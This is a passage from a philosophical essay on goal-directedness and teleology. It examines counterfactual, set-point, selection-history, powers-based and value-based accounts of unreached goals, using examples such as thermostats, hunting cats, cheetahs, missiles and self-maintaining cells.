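| a chair gets in the way | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Catches overall** | | **65%** | **9%** |

If a suitable proportion is one half, the first cat is hunting and the second is not, although the only difference between them is what their owners would do. Using the same set of possible cases for both cats would require deciding how common salmon is among all possible cases, and there does not seem to be a right answer. Braithwaite's theory has the same problem with the size of a variancy.

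Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the proportion would not identify the goal. Suppose that the first cat would catch 65 percent of mice but get to the cream 95 percent of the time, and that Ehring's bird would kill 4 percent of its prey and wound 90 percent. The goals are catching mice and killing prey, but any threshold low enough to include either one would also include getting to the cream and wounding prey, because those have higher rates of success.

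Some goals also have very low rates of success. A person who buys a lottery ticket in order to win may have one chance in ten million. Counting a very low proportion as suitable for lotteries makes the account trivial again if "suitable" means whatever proportion gives the right answer. Tugby mentions that Barbara Vetter has also raised a worry about triviality. A proportion seems more useful for describing how reliably a system reaches a goal we have already identified.

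### Growth under many conditions

For living things, one might choose the relevant cases based on the kind of organism. Stovall (2024) takes an approach of this sort in *The teleological modal profile and subjunctive background of organic generation and growth*. Stovall describes an organism's growth as "subjunctively robust", meaning that it would continue as usual under a variety of influences characteristic of its kind. Stovall arranges these conditions in a two-dimensional array and uses it to compare ferns with cacti and cheetahs with gazelles.

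This helps explain what an obstacle is. A month without rain might stop a young fern from maturing, while a cactus would keep growing. Even if the fern dries up, we can still say it was growing toward maturity, because it would have kept growing through the changes in light and moisture that ferns can typically cope with. One odd circumstance, such as an owner with some salmon, could change the single conditional about the cat and the mouse, but it is unlikely to change a whole pattern of conditionals.

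"Characteristic" can't mean "usual", however, because the great majority of fern spores die before becoming mature ferns. If characteristic conditions are those in which a fern develops as it should, then the account relies on a norm. This may not matter to Stovall, who wants a theory of what we mean when we describe organic activity as purposive, but it would matter to Nagel, who wanted to explain goals without teleological ideas.

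### What makes the counterfactuals true

Suppose someone found a counterfactual with no counterexamples. *Teleology* points out that the account would still be circular if only the dog's goal of getting out could make the counterfactual true.

But the system's physical makeup might explain both the goal and the counterfactual. Martin's wire, for example, is live because there is a voltage between it and the ground, even when an electro-fink is waiting to cut the power. The example shows that being live is not the same as the truth of one simple counterfactual, but being live could still be nothing more than the wire's electrical state.

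The counterexamples about goals are similarly good objections to defining a goal by what a system would achieve. Tugby takes them as a reason to consider irreducible goals, but says they do not prove that a counterfactual analysis is impossible. They also leave room for a physical account that isn't a counterfactual analysis, provided that one can find something that explains having a goal in the way that voltage explains a wire's being live.

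### Set points and representations

In a thermostat, the obvious candidate for a representation of the goal is the set point. Frederick Adams in 1979 and Roger Faber in 1986 proposed more generally that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. According to *Teleology*, Adams thought that a feedback system receives signals from this representation, not from the target itself. In a thermostat, the representation might be the position of the dial.

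Identifying a system's goal with its representation of the target avoids Scheffler's first difficulty, because the representation can exist when the target does not. It also determines the goal of a system that keeps missing in the same way. For example, a thermostat that settles at 18 °C still has a goal of 20 °C if its dial is set to 20 °C.

The main objection is that simple systems don't literally represent anything. A thermostat has nothing like a mind. People can read its dial, but the theory needs a representation that belongs to the thermostat whether or not anyone reads it. *Teleology* also points out that representing something that doesn't exist seems to require intentionality, the way thoughts are about things. It is unclear whether one can explain intentionality without relying on purposes.

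This is a good objection to calling the dial a representation, but the set point can function without being one. The arrangement of the springs and contacts determines the one temperature at which the controller's error is zero. If someone scraped the numbers off the dial, the error would still be zero at 20 °C. The same is true of the machine that keeps overshooting. Its error is zero when it faces the light, even though it never stops there.

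Identifying a system's goal by its set point can give surprising results, though. Suppose a pilot releases a burning flare and a heat-seeking missile hits the flare instead of the aircraft. *Teleology* says that a missile that misses because of decoys still had the goal of destroying the target. But if the missile's machinery only compares its heading with the direction of the hottest thing in view, it has no error left to correct when it hits the flare. The missile then seems to have reached its goal, even though the people who fired it have failed. This would not be true of a missile that could tell flares from engines.

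A cat has no dial, but it can learn and remember where mice live, so it is more natural to speak of representation. Something must then make a state of the cat's brain represent mice rather than voles or small moving shapes. Barandiaran and Rama describe a popular answer, teleosemantics, which explains meaning by biological norms that make error possible. Most work in this field bases those norms on natural selection.

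### Past successes

A cat may crouch at an empty mousehole partly because its ancestors caught mice that way. *Teleology* records a referee's suggestion that this history could settle what an unreached goal is, since the mice the ancestors caught existed even though the one this cat is waiting for doesn't.

This account works well for the cat, since none of its distant ancestors got cream by waiting at holes. It also works when success is extremely rare. Very few sperm ever reach an egg, so it would be hard to argue from a theory based on proportions that they swim in order to reach one. But every animal that reproduces sexually descends from sperm that did, which is enough for selection to favor swimming.

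Many goals have no such history, which *Teleology* gives as the reason selection can't be a general solution. Natural selection did not produce thermostats, and the astronomers who searched for Vulcan had no ancestors who left more children by finding it. An individual's own learning might account for some of these goals. If the dog in the cave has opened doors by pawing at them before, those successes can help explain why it is pawing now. But people often try to do things that no one has ever done.

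History also does not always pick out a single goal. When the cat's ancestors crouched at holes, they caught mice, filled their stomachs and kept their kittens alive, and all of these helped the habit spread. Even if catching mice was the means and the others were ends, there is still a choice about which to call the goal of the crouching.

Another objection is that this may not be a theory of goals. Desmond and Huneman describe how philosophers of biology came to treat apparently purposive behavior as a trait that natural selection had produced and that was "purposive in name only". On that view, the cat's crouching has a function, as its claws do, but the cat doesn't really have a goal. This may explain why cats crouch without explaining what a particular cat is trying to do when it crouches.

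### Powers directed at their outcomes

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for something more basic than directedness. Nick Kroll argued in 2017 that dispositions are directed at ends. On this view, to be soluble is to be in a state directed at dissolving when in water. Dropping salt into water either makes it dissolve immediately or starts a process directed at its dissolving. Kroll does not try to define "directed" in other terms.

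Many philosophers use the word "power" for a disposition that is a real and irreducible feature of a thing. Tugby suggests that goals might be a special case of the ends that powers are directed at. A system would be goal-directed if it had a plastic and persistent power. An electron's powers would also be directed at ends, but these would be too simple to count as goals.

This view allows for unreached goals, because things often have powers that never take effect. Salt that never touches water is still soluble, and a missile that never leaves storage is still directed at destroying a target. The missile's power makes the counterfactuals about what it would do true, so it doesn't matter if they have exceptions.

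The philosopher David Armstrong objected that a state directed at something that never happens seems to point to a thing that does not exist. One reply compares powers to thoughts, since people can think about unicorns. But thinking about a unicorn is not a tendency to produce one, so the two kinds of direction seem rather different. *Teleology* instead proposes that a power is directed at a type of event, not a particular one. Dry salt is directed at dissolving in general, even if it never dissolves.

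This reply assumes that the type exists even if nothing ever dissolves. That is a form of Platonism, the view that types exist whether or not they have instances. Aristotelians, who think a type needs at least one instance, can accept the reply for ordinary salt but not for an event that never happens anywhere. Manley and Wasserman also object that Kroll's idea of directedness is no easier to understand than that of a disposition.

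The powers account also seems to help less with Scheffler's second difficulty than one might expect. According to *Teleology*, the goal is whatever the system's characteristic powers are directed at. But the cat has powers to catch mice and to get to cream, and both are plastic and persistent. Only the first seems to be active while the cat is crouching, but the reason for thinking so is that signs of mice, not cream, started the crouching. The same evidence is available to a theory without irreducible powers.

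### Impossible goals

Ehring argued against Nagel using the case of Smith, a man who is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. *Teleology* accepts that the case may be just as serious a problem for explaining goals in terms of powers. Smith seems to have a goal, but it is implausible that he has a power to do something the laws of physics rule out.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are powers for impossible outcomes. Vetter denies that there are, because she ties powers closely to what is possible. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan allow for them. For example, a car might be disposed to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, even though no such surface could exist. *Teleology* again uses Platonism. If the type "traveling faster than light" exists without instances, Smith's behavior might be directed at it.

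This still does not cover goals that are logically impossible. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to construct, with a ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. It is hard to believe that there is a type of event that would count as doing it, and *Teleology* leaves open whether there are goals of this kind. It considers treating intentional action as having its own kind of directedness, but then there is no longer a single account of goals. Denying that Hobbes had this goal seems worse, since his having it best explains what he was doing.

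Counterfactuals about success also fail to explain Hobbes's goal of squaring the circle, because there are no possible circumstances in which he would have succeeded. History cannot explain it either, since nobody had ever squared a circle. Representation explains it much more easily, because Hobbes understood what a square, a circle and an equal area were, and he could combine these ideas without noticing that nothing could satisfy them all.

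Even a simple machine can have an impossible set point. Imagine a freezer that cools in proportion to its error, like the proportional thermostat, with k = 1 and g = 0.1. It is in a kitchen at 20 °C and is set to −300 °C, which is below absolute zero (about −273 °C). The freezer settles at (20 − 30)/1.1, or about −9 °C. If it is set to −400 °C instead, it settles at about −18 °C. These two impossible settings have different effects, so it would be wrong to say that the freezer is simply getting as cold as it can in both cases.

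As with the steam engine's governor, the freezer's behavior alone doesn't show what its set point is, so one would have to look inside and see which number the controller compares with its temperature reading. But the controller does contain that number, even though the freezer has no power to reach −300 °C.

### Which unactualized states each answer needs

Critics of unactualized states may be objecting to any of three claims: (a) that such a state causes the behavior, (b) that having a goal depends on what would happen in circumstances that do not arise, or (c) that naming the goal mentions a state that may never hold. None of these answers requires (a). Some defenders of powers hope to revive Aristotle's idea of final causes, but even on their view the cat crouches because of its present state, not because of a catch it never makes.

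| What fixes an unreached goal | (b) Does it depend on circumstances that do not arise? | (c) What might never hold? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system would achieve | Yes, by definition | The outcome |
| Success in a suitable proportion of cases | Yes, in many possible cases | The outcome, in any actual case |
| A set point | Partly, because the error would be zero at a temperature the room may never have | The temperature at which the error is zero |
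| A representation | That depends on what makes it a representation | Whatever it represents |
| A history of selection | Not on what this animal would do | This animal's success, though its ancestors succeeded |
| An irreducible power | No, because the power explains what would happen | The outcome, which may have no instances at all |

Selection does not avoid (b) entirely. Saying that crouching spread because it caught mice seems to imply a counterfactual about the past, that cats would have left fewer descendants if crouching had not caught mice.

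The powers account avoids (b) by making the goal more basic than the counterfactuals. But it relies on a kind of directedness that it cannot explain, and Tugby's version also needs types that exist without instances. Someone who objects to teleology for appealing to things that do not exist is unlikely to find this an improvement. A set point requires much less. It involves a counterfactual about when the error would be zero, but the controller's present construction makes it true, just as the voltage in a wire makes it true that current would normally flow if something touched the wire.

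## Whether explaining by a goal means explaining by the future

A thermostat is set to 20 °C, the room has cooled to 17 °C, and the boiler comes on. An engineer can explain this by the position of the dial, the reading of the thermometer and the wiring. Someone else might say that the boiler came on to warm the room to 20 °C. If the engineer has already mentioned every cause, it is hard to see what the second explanation adds, unless the warmer room is somehow another cause.

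### Wright's formula

Larry Wright, who defined functions by why a thing is there, gave a similar formula for goals. It developed an idea from Charles Taylor's 1964 book *The Explanation of Behaviour*. (This is not the Richard Taylor who attacked the cyberneticians.) In the version that Koons (1998) attributes to both of them, behavior B occurs for the sake of G if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

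The second condition excludes accidents. Suppose someone stumbles in the dark and their elbow hits the light switch. Hitting the switch tends to turn on the light, but that tendency isn't why the elbow hit it.

The formula replaces a future event with a tendency. A falcon's left turn can tend to lead to a catch even if this starling gets away, so the explanation doesn't need a catch. But a particular turn can't be caused by its own tendency, since it has no tendencies until it happens, so the second condition makes more sense if it is about a kind of behavior. The falcon turns left because turning toward a swerving bird has tended to lead to catches, either in chases this falcon learned from or in those of its ancestors. A person's behavior can instead be explained by a present belief about what usually works.

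Read this way, the formula's second condition is true of an ordinary thermostat only because of what the installer knew. The thermostat will switch on the boiler in a cold room even if someone has shut off all the radiators. The fact that boilers warm rooms explains why somebody connected the thermostat to a boiler, but not how the thermostat works from minute to minute. A device with Ashby's second loop, however, keeps a setting because that setting works, so the second condition is true because of what the device itself has done.

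Nissen (1983), in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior*, objected that Wright had not removed the threat of reverse causation for nonhuman behavior. The objection is fair if "it" in the second condition refers to this particular act, but not if "it" refers to a kind of act that has worked before. Nissen's objection about impossible goals is harder to answer. Hobbes tried to square the circle, but nothing he did tended to achieve this, so the first condition is false. The condition can also be false for ordinary errands, as when someone walks to a shop to buy milk without knowing that the shop closed down last week.

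Wright may not have wanted a purely causal reading. Nahas quotes his statement that teleological expressions are not "translatable into" causal ones, and finds two ways to read Wright's "because". On the first reading, consequences explain behavior only when they are also causes, as past catches are. This clearly avoids explaining by the future. The second reading, on which a goal explains behavior by being a goal, involves a different kind of "because" and needs more defense.

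### What a pull from the future would predict

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, considers several ways in which ends could really be causes. The simplest is that a future goal causes the behavior that leads to it, but this cannot account for goals that are never reached.

The philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan imagined a rock that seeks the center of the Earth. At each moment, the rock takes the available path that will move it toward the center fastest for some period afterward. If a bucket is below it, the rock falls in, because moving sideways would slow its approach now, even though going around the bucket would get it closer to the center in the end.

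Kodaj points out that this rule makes false predictions. It implies that a stone released by an astronaut in the International Space Station will head for the Earth, but a real stone floats beside the astronaut because both are in orbit. The model is also hard to extend beyond movement. A fetus does not become a healthy baby as fast as possible, and a general may delay an attack to win more decisively.

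Feedback and a pull from the goal would also differ when a signal is misleading. Suppose the sensor of the proportional thermostat reads 5 degrees too low. With k = 1, g = 9 and 0 °C outside, the balance becomes:

T = 9 × (20 − (T − 5))

With a bad sensor, the room settles at 22.5 °C instead of 18 °C. If a future temperature of 20 °C were drawing the room toward it, a bad sensor should make no difference. A falcon drawn by its future catch might turn before the starling swerved, but under the steering rule it turns slightly after.

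Kodaj proposes a different definition of what he calls "spooky" teleology. A system would have it if its plastic and persistent disposition to reach a goal could not be reduced to the properties of its parts or of other things. This definition involves no pull from the future, but it implies that someone who knew everything about a rat's parts and surroundings could still not explain how it finds the food in a maze. The thermostat does not meet the definition, since its behavior follows from the equations for its parts. Kodaj thinks organisms or minds might still meet it, if arguments for strong emergence succeed.

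### Two complete explanations

Denis Walsh argues that goals explain in their own right, without any such pull. His *Mechanism and purpose* starts from the claim that a scientific explanation must provide both an invariance relation, in which one thing changes in a regular way with another, and a description that makes this relation intelligible.

A mechanistic explanation shows how a mechanism produces an effect, and the effect changes with the mechanism. A teleological explanation shows how means help bring about a goal, and the means change with the goal. Walsh concludes that both explanations can be complete, and that replacing either with the other loses something.

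Nahas uses a contrast from William James to illustrate what might be lost. If someone puts a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings stay pressed against the card, but Romeo looks for a way around a wall that separates him from Juliet. A description of the route Romeo took would leave out that he looks for another way when he is blocked.

Fulda (2025), in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, spells out the dependence of means on goals in two counterfactuals, which go back to Scott Sehon and Walsh. Suppose a system did one thing in order to reach a goal. Then, other things being equal:

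- If reaching the goal had required something else, the system would have done that instead.
- If the goal had been different, the system would have done what the different goal required.

His example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and right if it had jumped right. To try the second counterfactual as well, suppose the cheetah might instead have been returning to her cubs, who are on the left.

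| The cheetah's goal | The gazelle jumps left | The gazelle jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the gazelle | She turns left | She turns right |
| Returning to her cubs | She turns left | She turns left |

The top row changes the circumstances while keeping the goal fixed, and the right-hand column does the reverse. If we only ever see the gazelle jump left, we can't tell from the cheetah's turn which goal she has. We can test the gazelle's jump in the same way, since the gazelle would have jumped in a different direction if the cheetah had come from the other side, or if the gazelle had been heading for water instead of escaping.

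"Other things being equal" has to cover many conditions. If catching the gazelle had required running at 200 kilometers an hour or lifting the latch on a gate, the cheetah would not have done either. Fulda allows for this by saying that a system draws on a repertoire of possible responses.

Bacteria are a harder case. Fulda says that a bacterium swims up a glucose gradient to get the glucose it needs for nourishment. But *E. coli* also swims toward α-methylaspartate, a chemical that resembles one of its nutrients but can't be used as food. To get food, it would have to ignore this chemical, and it doesn't. The first counterfactual would hold if the bacterium's goal were only to reach higher concentrations of whatever its receptors detect, but that uses the mechanism to decide what the goal is.

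### Changing the goal

Testing whether the cheetah's behavior depends on her goal would require changing the goal, perhaps by playing a recording of her cubs crying. The sound would change something in her brain and she would then turn, while her return to the cubs would still be in the future and might never happen.

Suppose a room with a thermostat is at 18 °C and someone turns the dial from 20 to 23. The heat supplied rises from 18 units to 45, and the room ends up at 20.7 °C. The means have changed with the goal, as Walsh and Fulda say. But the dial moved before the heat increased, and the room never reaches 23 °C, so that state cannot have had any effect. If the link between the dial and the controller had been broken, turning the dial would have changed neither the behavior nor the goal.

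In this case, changing the goal in a test just means changing a present internal setting. The same is probably true of the cheetah, although nobody can yet describe the setting. Means do depend on goals, and this seems to be because behavior depends causally on present states.

Fulda would not accept this as the whole explanation. He holds that a mechanism produces its effect, while a goal requires its means, and that requiring is not a kind of causing. Whether goals really set requirements is a question about norms. He also argues that a mechanistic explanation of the bacterium's swimming does not account for what it would have done under different conditions. That is true of a list of the events in the bacterium, but not of a rule like the falcon's, which also specifies how the falcon would turn in response to swerves the starling never made.

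Citing the goal does make an explanation more general. Fulda compares the cheetah with an amoeba that hunts smaller single-celled animals by following chemicals and engulfing what it catches. The amoeba has no muscles or nerves, so an account of the cheetah's mechanism would not apply to it. Yet both hunters change course when their prey does. "It is trying to catch its prey" describes a pattern that very different mechanisms can produce.

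Fulda's analogy is viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk have different molecules, but an engineer can use each one's viscosity and density to work out how it will flow through a pipe. The analogy gives us good reason to keep the word "goal" even after we know the mechanism, but weaker reason to accept a separate, noncausal kind of explanation, because nobody thinks honey's viscosity explains its slow flow noncausally.

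Biologists also explain things by an end state without mentioning a goal. Nahas discusses R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females, which the philosopher Elliott Sober called an equilibrium explanation. Suppose that 20 males and 80 females have 160 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average eight young and the females two. Parents who produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and if the tendency to produce sons is inherited, males will become more common until the advantage disappears at equal numbers. This works from almost any starting ratio, so we can explain where the population ends up without tracing its actual history. The explanation doesn't require the population to aim at equal numbers or the future ratio to affect the present one.

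This kind of explanation shows why a certain end state comes about. A goal is usually meant to explain why the system used the means it did, so Fulda's counterfactuals are about means. Knowing that many paths lead to the same end state isn't enough to explain that choice of means.

Walsh takes his argument to refute the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's principle that nothing can have two complete and independent explanations. Whether it does depends on what "independent" means. We can predict that a cheetah will turn right without knowing any neurology, so we can give either explanation without the other. But if an injury stopped the cheetah's eyes from guiding her legs, her turns would no longer depend on the gazelle, whatever her goal was. The goal explains her turns only if she has a working mechanism, so a defender of Kim could reasonably deny that the two explanations are independent.

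### Fulda's dilemma

According to Fulda, a satisfactory account of goals must locate them in the physical world and show that explanations need them. He thinks each of the two main accounts of goals in living things does only one of these.

The organizational account relies on closure of constraints to identify which physical systems have goals. But in Fulda's view, it turns an explanation by a goal into a causal explanation of how a system maintains itself. It also fits some goals badly. For example, an animal's body may be trying to lower its temperature slightly, even though the animal won't die if this fails.

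Walsh's ecological account gives goals a distinctive role in explanation, but it treats the system's physical makeup as a black box. It defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach by adjusting its responses to the opportunities and obstacles around it. But it defines opportunities and obstacles as whatever helps or hinders the system in pursuing its goals, so the definition is circular, as Fulda admits.

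This creates a dilemma. If goals are reduced to causes, they have nothing distinctive to explain, but if they are treated as primitive, their physical basis is left unexplained. He proposes using the accounts in two stages. Biologists would first identify goals from how organisms behave in their surroundings, then use closure of constraints to explain what kind of physical system can behave that way.

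This is a sensible division of labor, but it assumes that a circular definition is good enough for the first stage. Fulda defends the circular definition by saying that viscosity is also defined together with other concepts, such as density. The comparison is not very close. The viscosity of a simple fluid is the force per unit area needed to keep the fluid shearing, divided by the rate of shear, and we can measure both without knowing the viscosity. We have no similar way to measure an opportunity without first knowing the goal. Nagel's definition of a disturbance avoids this circle because it requires only a state G, not a goal.

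The dilemma is also less serious if goals don't need a noncausal role. One could say that a goal explains behavior because a present setting causes that behavior, and that we keep the word "goal" because different settings in different systems produce the same pattern. Fulda would call this reduction, but goals would still be useful in explanations.

### Whether biologists need goals

In 2022 Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek argued that the agency of organisms could fill gaps left by explanations that focus on genes. DiFrisco and Gawne reject this in *Biological agency* (2025). They argue that feedback mechanisms at many scales explain how organisms behave, and that natural selection explains why organisms have these mechanisms. They think agency explains nothing further, except in the special case of minds, and they find no evidence that the idea could advance experimental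 research.

One of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples is the healing of a wound. Biologists can study the signals that stop the bleeding, bring in immune cells and make skin cells multiply. Saying that the wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't help them predict when healing will fail. DiFrisco and Gawne also say that a goal must be linked to something detectable other than the outcome. Otherwise we infer the goal from the healing and then use it to explain the healing.

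In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball accuses that paper of a category error. He accepts that some people have presented agency as an alternative to mechanism, but he defends it as a phenomenon that has mechanisms. Photosynthesis is real even though we can explain it by the behavior of molecules, and nobody objects that the word adds nothing to the chemistry.

Ball also denies that selection can explain what DiFrisco and Gawne use it to explain. It may explain why foxes generally chase hares, but not why a particular fox stays with its young when a hare runs past. He argues that someone can find an adaptive reason for whatever the fox does, so "adaptation as such predicts nothing." This is an overstatement, because biologists test hypotheses about adaptation, for example by comparing how many offspring different animals leave. But he is right that we can't identify a particular fox's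 goal at a given moment from past selection.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Ball agrees that agency arises from evolved feedback mechanisms. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sultan says that there is nothing "supra-materialistic" about her view and that she regards the widespread existence of agency as a testable hypothesis. DiFrisco and Gawne seem to be right that there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could support a research program, as the same essay acknowledges.

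Their objection is much stronger against agency in general than against particular goals. Saying that a cheetah turned because she is an agent predicts almost nothing, but saying that she is after the gazelle predicts that she will turn right if the gazelle does. That claim would be wrong if she kept going left toward her cubs. We can check this before we know whether she will catch the gazelle, which provides the evidence they ask for besides the outcome.

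Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer biologists a way to decide when to talk about goals. The first of their two questions is whether a system is a candidate for having goals. To test this, they imagine moving the system to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time without having to be fitted back into one particular position.

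| System | Is it a candidate? |
|---|---|
| A human gene | No, because it needs the right place in the cell's copying machinery |
| A retrotransposon that carries its own copying instructions | Yes, within a cell |
| A heart or liver | No, because someone would have to reconnect it |
| A free-living cell | Yes |
| Most whole organisms | Yes |
| A honeybee colony | Yes, and beekeepers regularly move whole hives |

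Bourrat and Barron describe the test as crude and limit it to the goals of survival and reproduction. Requiring reproduction seems mistaken if the test is supposed to cover goals more generally. A mule in a new field will look for grass just as a horse does, even though mules are nearly always sterile.

Their second question is whether mentioning a goal makes an explanation more useful. They contrast "teleonomic" explanations, which use the language of purpose, with "algorithmic" ones, which describe the mechanism step by step. A full algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book, while "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough. This question is separate from the first, so a teleonomic explanation can be useful even for a gene or a heart. By their criteria, such an explanation is worth giving if it is a clear shorthand or suggests hypotheses to test. It is harmful if it misrepresents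 how something works, misdirects research, or leads people to take an "as if" literally.

Bourrat and Barron think Walsh has shown only that explanations by goals are compatible with mechanistic ones, not that they are irreducible. This fits the thermostat, where the explanations by the goal and by the dial are both correct, and the dial accounts for everything the boiler does.

One of their warnings also shows that claims about purposes can be tested. People once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring. Biologists later found that the workers collectively control the queen. The old explanation misled people, but they could discover the error only because the explanation implied something about how bees behave.

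## Whether having a goal implies a standard of success

A cheetah that loses the gazelle it is chasing has failed in a way that a stone rolling down a hillside cannot. A physical account of goals has to explain where the standard of success comes from, or show that a system can have a goal without one.

Philosophers use "normative" in at least three senses. Like Capraru, Millikan (2021) applies the term in *Biofunctions* to any measure from which actual cases can depart. Someone who looks at the evening sky and says that it ought to be sunny tomorrow is using a norm in this sense, which does not imply that the weather would be at fault if it rained.

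A norm can also be a condition of success or failure. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, points out that something can fail to meet such a condition even if it never could have met it. For example, Samuel Langley built a launching apparatus to give his aircraft its initial lift, but the laws of physics made that impossible. Finally, people call something normative when it concerns what is good or bad for someone. Millikan distinguishes this from success and failure. She thinks a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, but she does not mean that deafness is bad.

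If nine out of ten missiles of a certain type miss, one that hits its target is atypical but still succeeds. The hit is good for the people who fired the missile and bad for the target's pilot, but neither good nor bad for the missile itself.

Having a goal implies a condition of success, because saying that a missile's goal is to hit an aircraft specifies what would count as reaching that goal. It often implies a measure of how close the system came as well, since a missile can miss by 30 meters. But an unmet condition is not always a fault. Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, contrasts a desire to lock a door with a rule at Grandma's house that the door must be locked. A visitor who forgets the rule is in the wrong, but if the lock jams, the desire is frustrated without the door being in the wrong. A thermostat's goal seems more like the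 desire. When the dial is at 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the goal is unmet, but it doesn't follow that anything ought to be different.

### Bedau's useful marbles

Bedau thinks a goal requires something good. He rejects six attempts to exclude marbles in bowls by adding conditions about forces and variables, and concludes that value is what these systems lack. To test this, he makes a marble useful without changing how it moves.

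In one case, the marble and bowl are an organ in a creature's body, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the other, people put the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls just as it did before, but now it has a function and is part of a system with a goal. Bedau infers that value was at least part of what was missing before.

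By value he does not mean that somebody takes an interest in the marble. If goals depended on human interest, undiscovered forms of life would have none, and people could give a marble a goal just by caring whether it returned to the bottom. On his account, X is good for Y if, roughly:

1. Y is the kind of thing that has interests of its own.
2. Y's good does not depend on the value that anyone else places on Y.
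3. X promotes Y's interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant doesn't want it. However, helping something last is not enough to be good for it. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a vortex has no interests.

Bedau says we need a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices do not. One traditional theory is that a thing's good depends on its natural ends. Goals and interests would then explain each other. Bedau replies that two theories can depend on each other and still be informative. That may be true, but the two theories would not help anyone decide whether a thermostat should be classed with plants or with vortices.

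He also considers the worry that nature contains no values. He answers that biology needs only the idea that some things make a plant healthier or less healthy, which people can investigate without deciding what is just or fair. He accepts that if observers turned out to be projecting values onto nature, they might be projecting goals onto it too.

### Whether the marble needed value

One could reply that the marble gained a function because it became part of something that already had a goal. A creature that rights itself whenever it tips over is regulating its posture, and the marble helps it do so. On the goal-contribution theory, that is enough to give the marble a function, whether or not balancing is good for the creature.

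Bedau anticipates this reply and argues that putting the marble into a larger and more complex system is not enough, because a solar system with many planets, rings and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goals. That is true, but the creature differs from the solar system in two ways at once, since it both regulates something and benefits from doing so. The table adds two invented cases that separate regulation from benefit.

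| | Part of a system that regulates | Not part of such a system |
|---|---|---|
| Something benefits | The organ helps a creature to balance | A stone in a hollow keeps a plant's water from draining away |
| Nothing benefits | The organ keeps a creature upright where this does it no good | A simple equilibrium system in a lifeless solar system |

The stone plugs a crack at the bottom of the hollow and rolls back when the wind dislodges it. The plant would die without the stone, yet the stone does not seem to have a goal. Bedau can accept this because he says value is necessary but not sufficient for a goal.

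The creature that gains nothing by balancing is a more serious problem for him. Suppose a storm carries it to an island where hawks catch any animal that stands up, and where it could feed just as well lying down. It still rights itself whenever it tips over. It would be odd to say that it stopped trying to stay upright when it came ashore. So the marble's function seems to derive from the creature's goal of staying upright, which the creature can have even when achieving it does the creature no good.

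### Regulation that harms or helps no one

Real bodies also regulate things in harmful ways. When cells in a growing tumor run short of oxygen, they release signals that make blood vessels grow toward them, which compensates for the shortage and may help kill the patient. Bedau could say that the oxygen is good for the tumor cells, since they are alive. High blood pressure is harder to explain this way. After someone's pressure has long been high, the reflex that steadies it adjusts to the higher level and resists a fall, and no other living thing benefits.

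Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, defends a view of functions like Bedau's, on which a part of a living thing has a function only if what it does is, in itself, good for that living thing. This explains why the heart is for pumping and not for making a noise. An apparent counterexample is a man being tortured so badly that it would be better for him to die, even though his heart is still for pumping blood. Nguyen replies that the pumping only has to be good in one respect, not good overall. He says the same about animals that breed once and then die because their adrenal glands release lethal amounts of hormones during mating. The hormones are good in one respect because they help the animal reproduce.

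This reply may also apply to the reflex, since a steady supply of blood to the brain is good even if the pressure is too high. But the more easily something can count as good in one respect, the less this requirement excludes.

Nguyen's principle is also about functions, and goals may not need value even if functions do. *E. coli* swims toward α-methylaspartate, which it cannot use as food, and gains nothing by arriving. One could reasonably say that swimming toward chemicals of this kind is usually good for bacteria, but then the value belongs to the general habit and not to this particular swim.

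A missile has no interests, so any benefit has to go to its users. If they all die while it is in flight, it will still correct its course. Bedau says in a note that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, because an appropriate person might merely have believed or intended that it would be. This covers the missile, but it makes the missile's present goal depend on what people once thought.

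The note does not cover a torpedo that turns back toward the submarine that fired it, since nobody thought that turning back would do any good. Bedau would probably have to say that the torpedo only behaves as if it had the goal of reaching the submarine. But the torpedo will follow the submarine through every turn, and the crew can predict its course just as well by assuming that it does have that goal. Value seems better suited to explaining why it matters whether a system reaches its goal than to explaining what the goal is.

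### Norms from self-maintenance

Theorists who base goals on closure of constraints claim that living systems supply their own norms. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, finds the same argument for this in several works by Mossio, Bich and their colleagues. They argue that a system must act in certain ways because "otherwise it would cease to exist". On this view, an animal's heart ought to pump because the animal would die if it stopped. That is a fact, not just an observer's opinion, so they take the norm to be objective too.

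Their conclusion is about what parts ought to do, which Corti distinguishes from what is good or bad. He first tries the reasoning on something that lacks closure:

1. Rain can exist only if the sun warms bodies of water.
2. So if the sun did not warm them, there would be no rain.
3. So the sun ought to warm them.

Few people would accept the third step, although the first two are true. Corti then adds closure. Applied to the simplified cell whose enzymes, ribosomes and membrane maintain one another, his version of the argument goes like this:

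1. The membrane can last only if the enzymes make fats for its repair.
2. The enzymes can last only if the membrane keeps in the materials that ribosomes need to replace them.
3. So if the enzymes stopped making fats, neither the membrane nor the enzymes would last.
4. So the enzymes ought to make fats.

In a cell, the dependence runs in both directions. Corti agrees that this is an important difference between a cell and rain, but he argues that it is only a difference in what causes what. If one causal condition does not imply that the sun ought to warm the sea, then two causal conditions that form a circle do not imply that the enzymes ought to make fats.

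He considers several ways to rescue the argument:

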